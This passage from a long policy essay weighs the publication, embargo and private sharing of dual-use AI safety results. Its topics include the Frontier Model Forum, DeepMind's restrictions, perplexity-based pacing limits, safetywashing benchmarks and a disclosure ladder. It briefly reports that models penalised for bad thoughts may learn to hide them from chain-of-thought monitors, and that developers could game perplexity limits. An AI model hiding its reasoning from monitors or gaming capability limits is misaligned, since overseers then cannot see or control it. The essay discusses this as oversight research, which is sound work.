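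Greenblatt accepted that keeping safety research private could make sense if it produced much better capability advances than research aimed directly at capabilities, but he doubted that it did. If a few results cause most of the harm, researchers would do better to withhold those few than to stop publishing. They would have to recognise those results in time, though, and nobody did with induction heads.

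### Most ideas do not work

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought Leake greatly underestimated how hard it is to make AI more capable. He argued that machine learning has far more ideas than anyone can try and little knowledge of which are correct, so researchers have learned to ignore a new one unless it comes with strong experimental evidence or a respected name. Lawrence Chan, who had co-written the 2023 post on publishing interpretability research, agreed. He noted that people outside the leading companies can't see how far ahead those companies are, so they easily mistake an old idea for a new one.

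This reply applies better to speculation than to measured results. The hypothetical team has measured its 15% saving, and Gao thought that kind of evidence made other researchers pay attention. Chan said much the same, and advised anyone who had found an easy way to speed up training and confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments to reconsider publishing it.

In *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (November 2026), Cameron D. argues that even speculation about capabilities can do harm. Safety researchers often assume it can't, because capabilities experts have thought about these questions longer and harder, so nothing an outsider writes will be new to them. Cameron D. replies that some questions have a "high surface area", meaning many connected parts and many plausible lines of attack, so specialists can't follow all of them. For example, economists had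 studied choice for generations before prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, changed their field.

Thane Ruthenis, whom Cameron D. credits with some of the arguments, had earlier explained why large AI companies might overlook good ideas. They can pursue only so many at once, their staff follow the same trends, and online discussion influences which problems they notice. Anyone who thinks these companies misunderstand the danger of AI already believes that outsiders can see something the experts have missed, and those outsiders may also have better ideas for making AI more capable. Ruthenis also pointed out that a future model could search old forum posts for neglected suggestions.

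Cameron D. is right that expertise doesn't make outsiders' ideas harmless. But a question with many possible approaches also has many wrong answers, and an untested suggestion adds one more idea to a long list. Its value to a company depends on how much work it takes to test the ideas on that list. Testing them took a lot of work in 2024, when Gao and Chan were writing, and AI agents have since reduced it. Cameron D. did not know what to do about the conclusion and thought there might be nothing to do.

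Avoiding discussion of capabilities also makes safety research harder, because safety researchers need to know what models will soon be able to do. Gao valued understanding how the best capability researchers think, and he worried that people who are afraid to discuss a subject become afraid to think about it.

### Byrnes's waiting rule

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would resemble the human brain, proposed a middle course in which researchers with a risky idea first ask whether capability researchers will find and publish it anyway before AI becomes transformative. If so, they can keep it private and work on something else until it is published, even if the idea has some use for safety. They lose little by waiting as long as they have other important work to do, and if the idea is wrong, keeping it private saves others from wasting time on it.

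This differs from the decision rule in the first section, under which a short rediscovery time favours publication. The difference comes from *F*, the fixed benefit of publishing. Byrnes's rule works when safety researchers have no immediate use for the idea, so *F* is close to zero. It fails for the invented team's result, since waiting 2 months for others to publish would avoid a harm of 30 but give up a benefit of 130.

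The rule also works only if whoever else finds the idea publishes it. If an AI company keeps it as a commercial secret, the author goes on waiting after the harm has happened, and safety researchers never hear of the idea. Byrnes's rule therefore needs a deadline for disclosure, or at least some sign other than a paper that someone else has found the idea, such as a sudden fall in the price of a competitor's model.

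### Inside a closed group

The most detailed criticism comes from Beren (2023), a former Conjecture researcher. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* describes people who believed they had found something "super infohazardous". When they revealed the idea, it had often been in the public literature for years, with mixed results. They hadn't searched properly, since there is little point in checking whether an idea is new if one doesn't intend to pursue it. They hadn't tested it either, because testing counted as capability work. Even an idea that seems absent from the literature may not be new, because academics rarely publish failures and several doctoral students may already have tried it without success.

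Beren would allow secrecy only for an idea that clearly advances capability, works on real systems at scale, is not already known and has no use for safety. The last condition would rule out secrecy for any dual-use safety result. Byrnes objected to the condition that an idea work on real systems at scale. He argued that early rockets were worse than aeroplanes at everything aeroplanes do, so requiring an idea to beat existing systems would deny secrecy to the first steps towards a new kind of system. He also thought that people would ignore a stranger's guess about the next breakthrough but might notice the same guess in a keynote speech or with working code attached.

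Secrecy can also cause duplicated work. Conjecture cited avoiding redundant projects as a reason to share information, but its ideal was that staff with no need to know wouldn't even know how many secret projects there were. Only the coordinator could then reliably notice that two teams were doing the same thing, and nobody could notice it if the teams were at different organisations that both kept their work private.

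The effect on hiring is harder to see. In *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019. Secrecy evidently didn't stop recruitment, but these figures don't show how many people it put off. Private research leaves less public work for candidates to judge an employer by and for departing employees to show their next one. Conjecture also preferred not to hire people who find secrets difficult, which further narrows the pool of candidates. It expected secrecy to be hard on its staff, most of whom were immigrants with few friends outside the company, and warned that lonely or stressed people are more likely to leak. It suggested, among other remedies, giving people some work they could talk about and letting them tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret project.

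Beren's most serious complaint is that secrecy gives people power they can abuse. A person who claims to have a dangerous idea seems both clever and responsible, and nobody can test the claim. Leaders can defend a decision with reasons they say are too dangerous to share, and can use the same excuse to keep employees from comparing notes or to threaten a whistleblower. Conjecture had foreseen part of this and declared that knowing a secret was no sign of rank, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. But its rules would have done little to prevent these abuses. Leahy ran the company, had access to every secret and judged most leaks, so employees had no independent person to ask whether a secret was worth keeping. Beren named no organisation and counted no cases, so the essay can't show how common such abuses are.

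An outside panel would help. Conjecture planned one, but only for decisions to publish, so nobody outside would have examined a project that stayed secret. Beren expected any small circle of trusted reviewers to be overwhelmed with requests, and argued that most new insights come from people outside such circles, as Einstein's did when he was a patent clerk. The second objection matters less for a panel that only judges ideas. Lack of demand may be a bigger problem. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research* discusses a private research space that several laboratories would run together. Someone who made a very similar proposal had admitted that it didn't seem to solve a problem that any of the people contacted had.

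A closed group can still search the public literature without revealing its ideas, and such a search would have shown that many of the ideas Beren describes were already published. An AI model can do most of this search in an afternoon, but if it runs on another company's computers, the group has to reveal its ideas to that company.

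## Publication delays and private sharing at the large AI companies

Conjecture and MIRI kept results private mainly because they feared bringing AGI closer. The largest AI companies also keep some safety research to themselves, but they have products to protect, and the people best able to build on their papers often work for competitors.

### DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025)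 quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers now. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it.

Some papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions ones that contained sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons in which it did badly. Former researchers told the Financial Times that this caution extended to safety comparisons. A review that might catch a dangerous result could therefore also suppress evidence that a competitor's model was safer.

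A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the changes helped researchers, who were frustrated at spending time on work that the company then refused to release for strategic or competitive reasons. The same person said DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year. In defending the changes, this person acknowledged that competition was a reason for refusing papers. The rules are internal, so outsiders can't easily tell whether DeepMind has changed them since.

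A fixed six-month delay also doesn't suit dual-use safety results. The hypothetical team's delay came out at 16 months or 4 months, depending on how soon others would find its method, so six months would be too short in one case and too long in the other.

More importantly, a company can use its own result during the embargo. DeepMind could have applied the 15% saving to Gemini immediately. While the hypothetical team waits to publish, nobody is using its method to train a commercial model.

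### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have described

The evidence for the other two companies is mostly anecdotal. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects remarks by current and former employees, some public and some made privately to the essay's writer. The writer warned that the collection was neither thorough nor balanced.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that the company should publish more of it. Leo Gao, who works there, said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk. The accounts are compatible because French-Owen was describing a large effort on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. Much of that work may be engineering that nobody thought worth a paper.

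Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, recalled resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao had not felt such pressure but cautioned that he might be unusually good at ignoring it. A former policy researcher said approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution.

A prominent Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. According to the essay, Anthropic apparently weighed the benefit of each release against dual-use risk and commercial cost, and leaned towards publishing. Another senior researcher later said that staff were "generally very free to publish" but had to consider the effort of writing a paper.

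These remarks suggest that Anthropic was more willing to publish than OpenAI, but they can't establish it. The Anthropic sources were describing their current employer, while the people who criticised OpenAI had left it. Nobody has checked how many of the finished safety results at any of these companies were published.

One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally between companies. If that is common, an embargo works badly for safety, because engineers at competing companies in the same city hear the idea first, while a university group that could test it for faults has to wait for the paper.

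### Why outsiders cannot tell the motive

A company might keep a safety result private because it would help others build more capable models. It might also want to be known as the only safe developer, or to comply with a future law more quickly than its competitors. If a safety method works but costs too much to use, publishing it may lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. The essay calls withholding for such reasons "safety hoarding", but accepts that lack of time probably explains most unpublished work. Whatever the reason, outsiders see only that no paper has appeared.

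OpenAI was unusually open about its mixed motives when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The model writes out a long *chain of thought* before answering, but OpenAI showed users only a summary. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI explained that the full chain of thought might let developers monitor a model for signs that it was manipulating a user. This would work only if the model could express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow its content policies, and it did not want to show users text without that training. It also listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it had weighed.

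The safety argument is sound but incomplete. OpenAI later warned, based on its own experiments, that a model penalised for bad thoughts may learn to hide them. This is a reason not to train on the chain of thought. It supports hiding the text from the public only indirectly, by removing the pressure to clean it up that a company would face if it showed the text. Hiding it also stops competitors from using it for *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Worked reasoning is especially useful for this.

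Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each reason counted, because both led to the same decision. A decision about whether to show the raw text to outside safety researchers who had agreed not to train on it would have been more informative, since a company concerned only with safety would have little reason to refuse and one concerned only with competition would have little reason to agree. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its chain of thought visible, and OpenAI made its summaries more detailed the following month. The timing suggests that competition influenced how much OpenAI showed, though it still withheld the raw text.

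### Car companies and crash data

Interviews with employees of self-driving car companies offer evidence about why companies keep safety information private. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. Companies rarely share these records, although doing so could make every company's cars safer. The interviewees regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their employers an advantage. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes one of them as calling the data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a safety problem could be the first to reach the market.

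Some interviewees also feared that the data would reveal how their systems worked, since the way a company collects and labels its records gives clues about its machine learning. Dual-use safety results pose a similar problem, because the information that makes a product safer also helps a competitor build one. Employees could sincerely describe this second concern even if the first was the main reason for not sharing the data.

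Twelve interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and the two industries differ. A car company generally has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell driverless rides, so safety knowledge leads directly to revenue. AI companies have mostly been able to release models first and improve their safety later, which makes keeping safety knowledge secret less profitable. That may be changing, because the US government can now delay a release in practice, and a method that gets a model through review sooner would be worth keeping from competitors.

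### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI companies do have a private channel for some safety information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit founded in 2023. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

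- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the ability to act autonomously.

The members also agreed on what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, running safety evaluations, doing safety research and making "safety-specific" changes to how a company develops its models. The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders don't know what happens to a member that breaks it.

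The list of what Forum members share doesn't include alignment methods. A new jailbreak fits one of the published categories, but the invented team's method is neither a weakness nor a threat. Cheaper fine-tuning isn't a capability of concern either, since the Forum uses that term for what a model can do, not what it costs to train. Under these categories, members can warn one another that models have become dangerous without sharing techniques that would make them safer.

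The Forum has published little about the results of its information-sharing. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. Members had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses. The update doesn't give the number of reports or an example of one company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies.

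Motives were again mixed in one reported use of the channel. *Frontier Model Forum*, a marketing article that relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using it to help one another detect distillation by Chinese companies. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a committee of the US Congress in June that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a real safety concern, but the three companies were also protecting their products, which probably made cooperation easier than it would be on a result that one of them could use against the others.

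### Would sharing among the leaders contain a result?

Suppose the six members added dual-use safety results to their agreement, and one of them reported the invented method. The recipients could use it to reduce false statements, which is plainly a safety purpose. But training with the method also makes fine-tuning 15% cheaper, so a company that obeyed the agreement would still get the saving. A restriction on use works for a jailbreak because a company can fix its own model without attacking anybody else's, but it can't prevent a capability gain that comes from the permitted use.

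Giving the largest companies early access matters more than the earlier staged-release calculation implied. It suggested that an author could mostly ignore these companies because they would soon find the method themselves, but it counted every company equally. If a large company would take 6 months to find the method, early access gives it 15 × 6 = 90 percent-months, compared with 720 for a mid-sized company that would take 48 months. However, 15% of a large budget buys much more computing power than 15% of a small one. If the large company spends 50 times as much on fine-tuning, telling it alone frees up about as much computing power as telling six mid-sized companies. The large company is also closer to building the most dangerous systems.

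The method might also spread beyond the six companies. If ten people at each company knew it and each had a 99% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that all 60 would do so is 55%. Mid-sized companies might therefore have the method soon, but independent safety researchers would not, because they would follow the rules.

There is still a case for telling the leaders. More than a billion people use AI, most of them through a few companies' models, so a method that halves false statements does the most good there. Sharing with all six also avoids one cause of racing, because none of them gains a lead over the others, although all six would move faster. For the invented method, this case is strong only if the monthly safety benefit, *b*, is close to the monthly capability gain, *G*. But then publishing is even better, because it also helps independent researchers. Sharing only among the leaders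 seems most useful for results that a company can apply to its own safeguards and that would help an attacker if public. The agreement already covers results of this kind.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Guidance on sharing information about jailbreaks and threats should not be hard to write. It would be much harder to justify letting six competitors share a method for cutting costs and agree to withhold it from everyone else, whatever their reasons.

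### Measuring the pace of AI in public

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Companies can't agree on a pace without measuring it, and the measurements are useful to competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

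Anthropic was less open with more detailed evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Speeding up competitors would also reduce Anthropic's commercial lead, so we can't tell from this explanation whether Anthropic wanted to avoid accelerating AI development or to protect its lead.

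METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's conclusions depended on what was removed. It used this right to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the withheld evidence, but they know that an outsider saw it and roughly what is missing. That is much better than an embargo that outsiders learn about only because researchers talk to a newspaper.

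On 22 November, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, a kind of measurement that companies usually keep secret (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar appeal eight days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

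Perplexity, which the interpretability section used to compare model designs, comes from the probabilities that a model gives to unfamiliar text. If the model gives each of *N* tokens a probability *p*ᵢ before seeing it, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

perplexity = exp(loss)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Lower is usually better, but *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a less accurate model can have a lower perplexity, because perplexity also depends on how confident a model is.

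Anthropic answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI for sharing the data and published Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, objected to limits based on loss alone because pretraining loss doesn't register what a model learns from later reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces these figures, in which a higher score on the index means a more capable model:

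| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but was less capable overall than o1 or o3. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warned that developers could change their scores by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the companies' loss curves fall but not their levels.

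### What competitors learn from the curves

In the first section's terms, the curves are hints, because they contain no training method. The most valuable hints concern where a company's progress came from. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) read OpenAI's record as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. On this reading, nearly all of the progress, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from later training. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, with a large gain by GPT-6.2 and another in an unreleased model.

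A competitor that had given up on better pretraining now has a reason to reconsider, and it knows that OpenAI is holding back something stronger. The results call for caution because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and during the period changed how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement method might explain the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz thought this was possible but doubted it.

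Pachocki admitted that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He seems right, since competitors could already test the released models and can't learn from a curve how to reproduce the improvement. Disclosing the older points does especially little harm, because knowing that pretraining contributed little to o3 can't help anybody much in late 2026. The point for the unreleased model reveals more, but an agreement about future limits has to be based on recent data.

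OpenAI's disclosure also made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent. Twelve days after Pachocki's article, Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that the full version of the METR report already contained Anthropic's perplexity scores. If so, Anthropic published in December what it had removed in November as too useful to other developers. The data would have been almost as useful to them a month later, but by then OpenAI had disclosed first and people were publicly asking Anthropic to follow.

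The proposed limits would also create more research that companies have reason to keep private. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company barred from training a better model can still discover how to train one. It would accumulate unused methods. Somebody could leak or steal them, or the company could apply them all at once if the limit were relaxed and quickly catch up on much of the progress it had missed. A withheld method that gives a 15% saving would be one of them.

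Larsen and colleagues still supported a limit, because the delay itself would be valuable and the companies might lift it only gradually, or never. They wanted outside auditors to watch for cheating. For example, a capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, so it would look too weak to break any limit. They also wanted companies to restrict both the training of larger models and research on better training methods. An alignment team at such a company would then need permission to pursue its own discovery, and would have to decide whether a result was dual-use before finishing the experiments.

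## Tests and written procedures for deciding what to release

A rule for releasing dual-use safety results doesn't help an author who doesn't notice that a result is dual-use. Christiano and colleagues foresaw that their method would have wider uses, but the team that described induction heads had much less reason to expect that others would use them to design more efficient models. Researchers have since developed measurements that could give some warning. They have also written procedures for what to do next, but these have hardly any track record.

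### A capability score from many models

AI safety has dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether these benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't. The title is their word for presenting a capability gain as progress in safety.

They took 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that each benchmark had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the weighting of the 12 results along which the models differed most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

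capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Here *z* is the model's rescaled result on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and a large Mixtral model scored 4.85.

The next step was to rank the models by capability score, rank them again by each safety benchmark (with higher always meaning safer), and compare the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation:

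*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues called anything under 40% low. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%.

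| Safety benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common human misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
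| RMS calibration error | Is as confident as its accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resists one kind of automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The calibration figure is a correlation with accuracy on one broad test of knowledge, not with the full capability score. A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety. On WMDP, this is almost guaranteed because correct answers count as unsafe. The sycophancy result is more informative because the scoring doesn't automatically count a capable model as sycophantic.

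About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, and a benchmark's subject did not reliably predict whether it would. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation with capability was −37.3% for the version with ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the version whose questions contain enough information to answer. Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments about what counts as safety research are unreliable, and that everyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. This is a problem for the advice Hobbhahn and Chan gave interpretability researchers, which relied on authors judging for themselves how useful a finding would be for capability.

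### Why the correlation can't classify a method

The invented team from the first section halved its model's false statements, so the closest benchmark in the table is probably TruthfulQA. That benchmark's 81% correlation with capabilities doesn't mean the team was doing capability research all along, because the correlation compares different models. Larger and better-trained models repeat fewer misconceptions, but this doesn't show how training a single model to repeat fewer misconceptions affects its other abilities. Similarly, taller children read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read doesn't affect the child's height.

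Ren and colleagues supply a good example themselves. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. It splits into a calibration error and a second term that depends only on accuracy. For a model that always states the same confidence *c* and is right a share *a* of the time, the two terms are

(*a* − *c*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

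and lower is better.

| Model | Right | Confidence | Calibration error | Accuracy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Same model, recalibrated | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| More capable model | 90% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The third model is as badly calibrated as the first, yet it gets the best total. Across real chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. But the recalibration in the second row changed no answers. A reviewer who relied on the correlation would classify a method that only improves calibration as capability work.

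Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model. But they don't trust the field to keep the model fixed, since later work tends to drift away from such norms. That concern is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but it matters less to an author deciding whether to publish, because the author runs the comparison and can keep the model fixed.

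The opposite mistake, treating a low correlation as proof that a method is safe to release, is more dangerous. A training technique that made models resist jailbreaks might also make them much cheaper to train, and the benchmark's correlation would still be −28%. None of these scores measures how much a method saves, so the invented team's 15% saving would not appear in any of them.

The correlation is more useful for estimating the benefit of publishing. Ren and colleagues argue that if a property improves as models grow, safety researchers should work on something that won't improve on its own. Other developers would get part of the safety benefit from their next model even if the team didn't publish, so the monthly benefit *b* in the decision rule shrinks with each generation. A team working on common misconceptions should allow for this, but a team working on sycophancy had no reason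 to in 2024, when larger models were more sycophantic. Those results are now old, and Ren and colleagues advised repeating the analysis whenever training methods change.

### Measuring one model before and after

The direct way to learn whether a method raises capability is to test the same model with and without it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study done under an Anthropic fellowship programme, included such a test. In the study, AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and unsupported claims. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, wrote a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result.

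For each safety benchmark, the program calculated how much of the room for improvement the method had used:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall. It also tested the model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. If the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's on any of these tests, the method was disqualified, however safe the model had become. Some proposals from human researchers were disqualified for this reason.

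Chen and colleagues were guarding against methods that make a model safe by making it less capable, so their check catches only drops in capability. A method that raised the mathematics score by 20 points would pass. An author worried about capability externalities needs to use the same comparison to check for gains as well.

The check can also miss fairly large differences between models. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the original model gets half of them right. Its confidence interval then extends 1.96 × √(0.25/500), or about 4.4 percentage points, either side of the score. The two models' scores would have to differ by nearly 9 points before their intervals stopped overlapping, and most of the interesting differences would be smaller. Comparing the models question by question removes much of the noise, and using more questions removes some of the rest.

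Savings need a separate measurement. The team should fix a target score, train with and without the method until the model reaches it, and compare the computing power:

saving = 1 − (compute with the method / compute without it)

The invented team's result corresponds to 85 units instead of 100.

Even a careful before-and-after test would have missed most of the capability externalities in this history. RLHF at first seemed to reduce capability on some standard tests, and Goodfire's method showed almost no change because it made grading cheaper. The induction-heads paper had no before and after to compare. A before-and-after test detects gains only on the tasks it includes, so it should include work that customers pay for and record every cost, including the cost of grading.

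The same study helps somewhat in estimating rediscovery time. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research for ideas for fixing seven of the ten faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unfair, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But a rival could use agents with the same advantages. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the chips. If a fault has public benchmarks and a team found its remedy by raising the scores, the team should assume that others could find an equally good remedy within days, though not necessarily the same one, with the same side effects on training cost.

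### Navaie's disclosure ladder

Once a team believes its result is dual-use, someone has to decide how much to release and be answerable for that decision. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out the most detailed procedure for this, although its main aim is stronger evidence for claims that AI systems are safe. The first of the eight principles in its proposed code requires researchers to release code, data and trained models before publication, and a disclosure ladder governs the exceptions.

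| Level | Name | What the team releases |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Public | Code, data where the law allows, tests, overall results |
| L1 | Public with redactions | The same, without prompts, weights or details that would add capability |
| L2 | Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who accept conditions |
| L3 | Delayed release | The existence of the result and the reason for waiting; the rest later |

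Navaie aims to separate the evidence for a claim from the means of reproducing a capability. Similarly, drug companies publish their trial plans and the side effects they found, but not how they make the drug. A team can use two levels at once, giving a result to two outside groups (L2) while delaying general release (L3), so the levels are not really a single sequence.

A committee has to approve every restriction. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. In a company, the internal safety team can take the expert's place if the knowledge is proprietary, though not alone when the claim is a serious one. The members complete and sign a template with five parts:

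1. a threat model, meaning who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the harm is and how large;
3. whether redaction, summarising or controlled access would reduce it;
4. the level on the ladder;
5. a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

Any missing part is sufficient reason to refuse the restriction. The committee then publishes a log entry with the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and its members' names. Anyone can appeal on the ground that the restriction is too broad, the committee wasn't independent, or the review date has passed. A committee with at least half new members then decides the appeal.

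Under Navaie's procedure, work is public unless three named people sign a reason for keeping it secret, and every secret has a review date. Conjecture's policy had the opposite default, with new technical work that might advance capability starting out secret. A drawback of Navaie's procedure is that nobody reviews a decision to release, so a team that publishes everything never goes before the committee.

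### The invented result on the ladder

The team first has to decide how strong a claim it is making, because Navaie scales the duties to the stakes. An ordinary experimental claim needs an analysis plan, full reporting and a package that lets others repeat the work. A claim to reduce catastrophic or deceptive failures also needs either an attempt by outsiders to break it or an independent replication, and any restriction needs a named external reviewer. "Our model makes fewer false statements" is an ordinary claim, but if the team writes in its abstract that the method makes models less deceptive, it has to meet the additional requirements.

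Navaie's second principle requires researchers to report all results, so the team would have to log the 15% saving as a restriction, even if it would have preferred to publish only the drop in false statements.

The next step is to form a committee. The lead researcher and a safety researcher from another organisation are easy to find, but the outside expert is harder, because most of the people best able to judge a saving in fine-tuning work for companies that would want it. An academic who has trained medium-sized models is probably the best choice.

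If others would take 24 months to find the method, the template might look like this:

| Part | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | No misuser; mid-sized developers get better models for the same money |
| Plausibility and size | Nearly certain; 15 × 24 = 360 percent-months, against a benefit of 120 |
| Mitigation | Withholding code slows weaker groups; only withholding the idea slows strong ones |
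| Level | L0 for the test questions and scoring; L2 for two groups that will check the result; L3 for the method and the saving |
| Review | Month 16, or earlier if someone publishes the idea or fine-tuning suddenly gets cheaper |

If rediscovery would take only 2 months, the decision rule favours publishing, and the team should publish at L0 without consulting a committee. In cases near the boundary, the committee's speed matters because finding three people and scheduling a meeting can easily take a month.

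The log entry needs more careful wording than Project Zero's early notices. A competitor who read "Training method and cost figures withheld" would learn that a safety team has found something that affects costs. "Method withheld" is vaguer and still true. The review date also reveals information, because anyone who knows the decision rule can infer from a 16-month wait that the team expects rediscovery to take longer than that. The team could instead schedule a review every four months, which would reveal less and require the team to update its estimate.

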